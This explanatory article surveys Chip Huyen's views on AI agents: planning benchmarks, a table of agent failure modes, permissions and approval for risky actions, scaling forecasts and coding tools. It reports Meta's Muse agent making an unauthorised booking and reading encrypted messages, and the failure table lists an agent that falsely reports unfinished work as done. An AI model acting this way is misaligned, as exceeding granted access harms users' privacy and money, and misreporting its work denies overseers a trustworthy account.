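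Conventional planners still need much less computation, typically finishing within seconds on a single processor core, and they did better on some kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while the best conventional planner solved 34. A builder who can describe a problem this precisely should try a conventional planner first, for the same reason Huyen would try linear programming on the electricity schedule.

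Huyen thought even a model that couldn't plan could be part of a planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) gives some support for this for weaker models. GPT-5-mini solved 77% of planning tasks on its own and 92% inside a system built around a formal planning language. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% either way.

All these tests give the model a full account of what each action does, which Huyen said models lacked. GPT-3.5 was given this information and still failed, so information alone wasn't enough. But the shop agent must also work out what the customer means by "last week", which the tests leave out.

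### What can go wrong, and how to measure it

Huyen recommends listing the ways an agent can fail and measuring how often each happens. The examples below are hers, and the one about repeated searches comes from her later experience. She also proposes most of the measures, but those for missed goals and false success extend her descriptions.

| Failure | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid tool | The plan uses Bing search, which the agent doesn't have | Share of tool calls that name an unavailable tool |
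| Wrong parameters | A converter from pounds to kilograms gets two parameters instead of one, or the value 100 instead of 120 | Share of calls with invalid parameters and, separately, with incorrect values |
| Missed goal | The user wants a trip to India for $5,000, and the agent plans one to Vietnam or exceeds the budget | Share of tasks that meet the goal and every constraint |
| False belief in success | The agent assigns hotel rooms to 40 of 50 people and reports that it has finished | Share of supposedly finished tasks that fail a separate check |
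| Faulty tool output | A tool that writes database queries returns a wrong one | Error rate of each tool when tested alone |
| Inefficiency | A search agent opens the same pages again and again | Steps, time and cost per task, compared with a person or another agent |

To measure planning errors, Huyen suggests building a set of test tasks, each with a list of available tools, and having the agent generate several plans for each task. She would then count how many plans are valid and how many attempts the agent needs to produce a valid one. Calling a tool that isn't on the list is the easiest failure to prevent, and some model providers' software already rules it out, though that software can't guarantee that the parameter values are correct.

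A missed goal can be much harder to spot. In the keynote, Huyen described an agent that must find how many people bought products from a certain company last week. It gets the list of products, finds the number of orders for each, and adds them up. According to the write-up published with the talk, this doesn't give the number of people, because someone who bought two products may be counted twice. Every tool call could be valid and every tool could work perfectly, so the team would have to compare the final answer with one it knew to be right.

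Opening 100 web pages is tedious for a person but trivial for software that can open them all at once, so a high number of visits doesn't necessarily make an agent inefficient. For the prediction-market agents that Huyen described to SuperDataScience, a more useful measure is the number of distinct pages as a share of visits. About a thousand visits to 20 pages works out at 2%. If such a request cost $1 to $2, the developer paid 5 to 10 cents for each distinct page.

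Krohn, the host, suggested saving each page after the first visit. Huyen answered that web search often returns only the part of a page that best matches the query, so a second visit may return a different passage. A saved copy can also go out of date, which matters for news but much less for an explanation of a technical term. A developer therefore needs to count distinct passages as well as distinct pages to tell how many visits were wasted.

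### What should an agent be allowed to do?

Huyen wants builders to decide how much automation to permit for each of an agent's actions. An agent can repeat a failed search, but it may not be able to reverse a bank transfer. For risky operations, such as updating a database or merging a code change, the agent should ask a person for explicit approval or leave it to them. Huyen compares an unreliable agent to an intern, whom no company should let delete its production database. She told SuperDataScience that websites and apps can help by giving agents less permission for dangerous actions.

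Huyen doesn't want to rule out autonomous agents, though. She hopes that security measures will one day be good enough for people to trust them, and says she would trust a self-driving car more than the average stranger to give her a lift. Comparing agents with people is fair, since people make mistakes too. But before letting an agent make payments, a company would need to know how often the agent and the company's staff each make payment errors, and how easily an outsider could manipulate either.

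ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, comes close to what Huyen recommends. It lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, buy things for their users. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as Face ID. The payment network issues a token in place of the card details only after that approval, and the agent never sees the real details. An agent that chooses the wrong item therefore can't use the wallet to pay for it until the user approves, even if the model ignores an instruction to ask first.

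Meta's personal agent, Muse, shows why such a barrier is useful. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) describes employees' reports that it made a booking without authorisation. It also got into encrypted personal messages, according to internal posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). A rule that requires approval only for write actions wouldn't have stopped the agent from reading messages, so private data needs its own permissions.

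Approving every purchase takes time, and people who do it often may stop reading what they approve. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A spending limit caps the loss from bad purchases, though it doesn't prevent them. An agent with $100 a month for groceries can waste at most that much. No such limit works for email, where a single message to the wrong person can do serious harm, so it makes sense to keep approving each message for longer.

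## How far and how fast she expects AI to progress

In October 2025 the host of Lenny's Podcast asked Huyen what would change over the next two or three years. She said that base models, meaning models after pre-training alone, had "probably not quite maxed out", but that more leaps like those between the early GPT versions were unlikely. She expected most of the improvement to come from post-training and from the applications built on top of the models, and she was excited about audio and video.

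She hedged this more than most of her advice. She saw merit in the view but wasn't sure how true it was. Earlier in the interview, she had said she couldn't see much of what the big labs were doing.

One of her reasons was GPT-5. Each GPT up to GPT-4 had been much better than the one before, but she thought it was debatable whether GPT-5 was as big a jump. The host countered with a point from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, that developers now release models more often, so each step looks smaller. That seems a fair objection, because OpenAI released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and people who had used them saw only the last part of the jump when GPT-5 came out.

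Voice assistants are an example of what she meant by progress without a better base model. A typical one turns speech into text, writes an answer and turns the answer back into speech, and every stage adds delay. It also has to stop when the user interrupts but carry on when the user only murmurs "mm-hmm". Huyen thinks a small classifier could tell interruptions from murmurs, and that much of the delay is an ordinary engineering problem.

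### Running out of text

Her other reason was that developers had more or less used up the text on the internet. This matters to her view because she entered the field believing in scale. Wilson (2025) writes in *Navigating AI's New Frontier with Chip Huyen* that a sentence in the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition model, changed the course of Huyen's career. The sentence was a prediction that results would improve if researchers just waited for more computing power and data. Huyen went to NVIDIA to learn about computing and to Snorkel AI to learn about data.

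In May 2023 she called it a realistic concern that developers would run out of internet text within a few years (Huyen, 2023). A trillion tokens is about 15 million books' worth of text, and training sets were growing much faster than the supply of new text. AI-generated text was also filling the web, so new models might learn from the output of old ones. She expected companies with large private collections of text, such as medical records or podcast transcripts, to have an advantage.

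*AI Engineering* adds electricity as a second bottleneck. According to *AI Engineering by Chip Huyen*, a reader's notes on the book, models grew about a thousandfold between 2018 and 2021, and another thousandfold increase would mean 100 trillion weights. The same chapter quotes a rule of thumb that the best use of a fixed computing budget is about 20 training tokens per weight. A model of that size would need 2,000 trillion tokens, over 130 times as many as the training set of Meta's Llama 3.

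Her 2023 post cited *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The paper's updated forecast is that training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than the rule of thumb recommends. Huyen's 2025 remark puts the limit at or just before the start of that range, but she gave no figures. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, or add private data, audio and video. So the shortage is a good reason to expect less from adding more web pages, but a weaker reason to expect no more big leaps.

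Computing power may not be the obstacle either. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that training runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would probably be possible by 2030, and that electricity would most likely be the first limit. That would be a scale-up comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This doesn't directly contradict Huyen, since she was talking about the years to 2027 or 2028 and a larger run doesn't guarantee an equally large gain in ability. But it makes her forecast less likely to hold towards the end of the decade.

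### Better answers from the same base model

Huyen distinguished the base model's ability from the performance users notice, which can improve even when the base model does not. Her main example was test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. If a model answers a maths question four times, giving 42 three times and 20 once, the software returns 42, the most common answer. A model can also use the extra computing power to reason for longer before it answers.

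Some arithmetic shows how much voting can help. If a model is right with probability $p$ and answers three times independently, the chance that at least two answers are right is

$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For a model that is right 70% of the time, this gives 78% accuracy without changing the base model. Five answers would give 84%.

It is optimistic to assume that a model's answers to the same question are independent. If the model always solves the same 70% of questions and always makes the same mistake on the rest, voting leaves its accuracy at 70%. On a question it gets right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of three independent answers lowers its chance of being right to 35%. Voting helps most when a model's wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next.

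Huyen (2024) describes how her team used a model to read information from product photos. For the same photo, it succeeded about half the time and otherwise responded that the image was blurry or the text too small. The team queried it up to three times per photo. If the attempts were independent, that would raise the success rate from 50% to 87.5%, with an average of 1.75 calls per photo. Retrying worked because the failures were obvious; the software would have accepted a confident misreading of the label on the first try.

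When failures aren't obvious, a second model called a verifier can score the answers and pick the best. In OpenAI's experiments on maths problems, a verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger, according to the notes on *AI Engineering*. Results improved up to about 400 answers per question, then got worse. OpenAI attributed the decline to the greater chance that a larger set includes a wrong answer that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Huyen doubted that anybody would pay for 400 answers in a real product, since two cost roughly twice as much as one.

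### What happened after October 2025

A month after the podcast, Huyen was already describing rapid progress in whole systems. In the conference talk *Coding with AI* (2025), she recalled that in early 2024 models couldn't reliably finish many tasks that needed more than five or ten steps. By 2025 they could manage about 14. Moments later she gave three or four steps for older models and seven or eight for newer ones, so the numbers are rough, but both pairs show a clear improvement. Because errors compound, doubling the number of steps at the same overall success rate means roughly halving the error rate per step.

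By June 2026 she sounded more impressed. She told SuperDataScience that the complexity of the tasks she could do with AI was going "way, way up" and that it had become harder to predict how long anything would take. Companies had told her that a significantly better model arrived every two or three months. This fits poorly with the idea that the most dramatic years were over, but it doesn't strictly contradict the October forecast, because she was now talking about what she could get done with finished products.

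Test results discussed in the same interview also point to fast progress. METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a task would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Krohn, the host, told Huyen that Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader, had reached about eight hours and Claude Mythos at least 16. METR couldn't give a more precise figure for Mythos because it had no reliable tests for longer tasks. But METR tests a finished model working as an agent, with tools and time to think, so its results don't measure the base model alone.

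Perplexity comes closer to the base model. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ tokens that actually come next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Pre-training minimises the quantity inside the brackets, so a large fall in perplexity between generations would be fairly direct evidence that base models are still improving, though it wouldn't show how much more useful they had become.

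Her narrow claim about base models is still open, with a year or two left in the forecast period. METR's task lengths don't show how much of the gain came from post-training and applications, where she expected it. But anyone who took the forecast as a reason to plan for modest progress would have planned badly. Most builders rent the finished model, so the source of an improvement makes little difference to them.

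### When software costs almost nothing

In the June interview, Huyen said the cost of building software was approaching zero. She meant the cost of writing it, since running it can still be expensive, as she had found with her research agents. She didn't expect to build a rival to Google Search in a weekend. But she could now make small tools for herself whenever she wanted, and strangers could copy them just as easily, as someone did with GoodAIList.

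Huyen finds it odd that people haven't come up with more good ideas now that building is easier. On Lenny's Podcast she called this an "idea crisis", thinking of employees who got stuck at hackathons. She tentatively attributes it to specialisation, because people who learn to do one thing well seldom see the whole of a problem and so find it hard to think of what to build.

This is also why she emphasizes system thinking, the approach behind both her technical books. She was once trying out an unfamiliar hosting service and kept hitting a bug. The AI changed the settings and then the code, and then suggested a different language, but the cause was outside the application. Eventually she read the documentation herself and found that her payment tier didn't include the feature she needed.

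The example illustrates the skill well, but it can't show that the skill will stay scarce. An agent that checked the account and read the price list could have found the fault, and Huyen herself wondered whether experts could teach models where to look. Her broader argument, that narrow skills are easier to automate than the ability to combine them, is plausible, though progress on longer tasks suggests that models are becoming able to do some of the combining too.

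### Who gains from coding tools?

Huyen thinks companies struggle to tell whether coding tools make their engineers more productive. They see more code and more proposed changes, but she considers the amount of code a poor measure. The time a task takes doesn't work well either. She is happy for an agent to take a day over a task if it needs only half an hour of her attention, because she can start other tasks in the meantime.

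The best evidence she offered on Lenny's Podcast was a trial at a friend's company with about 30 to 40 engineers. The manager privately sorted them into high, average and low performers, then gave a random half of each group access to Cursor, an AI code editor. In his opinion, the high performers gained the most, followed by the average ones. He thought the high performers already knew how to solve problems and used Cursor to solve them better, while the low performers tended to let it work with little oversight.

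Randomising within each group was a good idea, and more than most companies do. But each group had only 10 to 13 people, so perhaps six in each used Cursor. If one of six equally productive engineers doubled their output, the group's average would rise by 17%. The manager also judged the results himself, presumably knowing who had the tool, and Huyen reported no figures. The trial is little more than a reason to look for the pattern elsewhere.

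Another company told her that its senior engineers were the most resistant to AI tools because they thought the code was bad. She couldn't reconcile the two reports, but they may not conflict. Senior engineers aren't necessarily top performers, and people can benefit greatly from a tool they would rather not use.

Managers' preferences are also inconclusive. Huyen asks executives to ask their managers whether they would rather have expensive coding agents for the whole team or one more employee. Almost all the managers choose the employee, while executives tend to choose the agents. She suspects that managers want larger teams to help their careers.

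Some firms are already reorganising so that senior engineers write guidelines and review code, while junior engineers and AI produce it. Others have dropped work they used to outsource. Huyen worries about where future senior engineers will come from if companies stop hiring juniors, and says she has no answer. In *Coding with AI* she suggested treating junior jobs more like internships, which companies pay for partly to train people they may want later. She also liked the host's idea that juniors could use AI to learn faster, since they can now build and launch a whole product themselves.

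### Robots and a world without documentation

With software getting easier, Huyen has become interested in robots. Her definition of an agent also covers robots, since a self-driving car perceives the road and acts by steering and braking. But while a software tool usually comes with a description of what it accepts and returns, nobody has written down how hard a robot can squeeze an egg without breaking it. People learn such things by handling objects for years.

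She thinks AI now plans well when it understands its surroundings, so the missing part is a model of what physical actions lead to, which researchers call a world model. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) describes world models as a basis for AI systems that can simulate the physical world, or at least a useful approximation of it, and reports a surge of announcements over the previous year. Her argument is consistent with the planning tests described earlier, in which strong models did well once they had a full account of every action. Those tests don't show how accurate a learned account has to be before a robot can rely on it.

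A robot also needs to move well, because even a good plan is useless if the robot trips over a wire. Huyen takes this distinction between reasoning and movement from the head of Unitree, a Chinese robot maker whose machines have performed kung fu by combining about 20 recorded movements. He expected them to generate arbitrary new movements within six months, though his company sells the robots.

Some of the work can go into changing a robot's surroundings instead of improving the robot. Delivery robots have had to ask passers-by to press the button at pedestrian crossings. Someone at a delivery-robot company told Huyen that some cities let the robots request a green light through software. This is much easier than building a robot that can find and press every kind of button, but it works only in cities that have installed the system.

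### AGI, risk and the problems that remain

A listener asked Huyen when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would arrive. She answered by referring to the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, which depended on a definition of AGI. She thought Microsoft had already invoked that definition, so AGI was here by that standard, though she added that it depended on whose legal team one asked. She was half joking and offered no evidence that Microsoft had invoked it. Meeting a contractual definition also wouldn't show which jobs AI can do.

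Huyen's remarks on safety and regulation are mostly practical. Her note on common pitfalls lists abuse of a product and offensive responses from it as safety problems, and copyright and privacy as compliance problems. On Lenny's Podcast, she said regulators might require voice bots to disclose that they are AI, since some companies want theirs to pass for human. When Krohn described how the tasks in METR's tests were getting longer, Huyen called it scary.

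Her 2023 post comes closer to addressing alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want. Developers often train a model on human judgments of which of two replies is better. In one such pair, a user asked how to get a dog high, and Huyen preferred the reply that had been judged worse. She concluded that no single mathematical formula could capture human preferences because they vary so much. The objection applies to any lab that trains one model for everybody, and collecting more judgments doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide whose preferences count.

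She is optimistic about the future of work, unlike an economist friend who has told some governments that they can't afford to keep up and shouldn't try. She thinks people will always have problems to solve, many of them between people. A founder once pitched her a platform for coordinating agents that was supposed to fix poor communication between product teams and engineers. She told Krohn that she didn't think this was a technical problem, and that another tool wouldn't make the two groups get along. She is probably right about that, but having plenty of problems to solve doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay a junior engineer to work on them.
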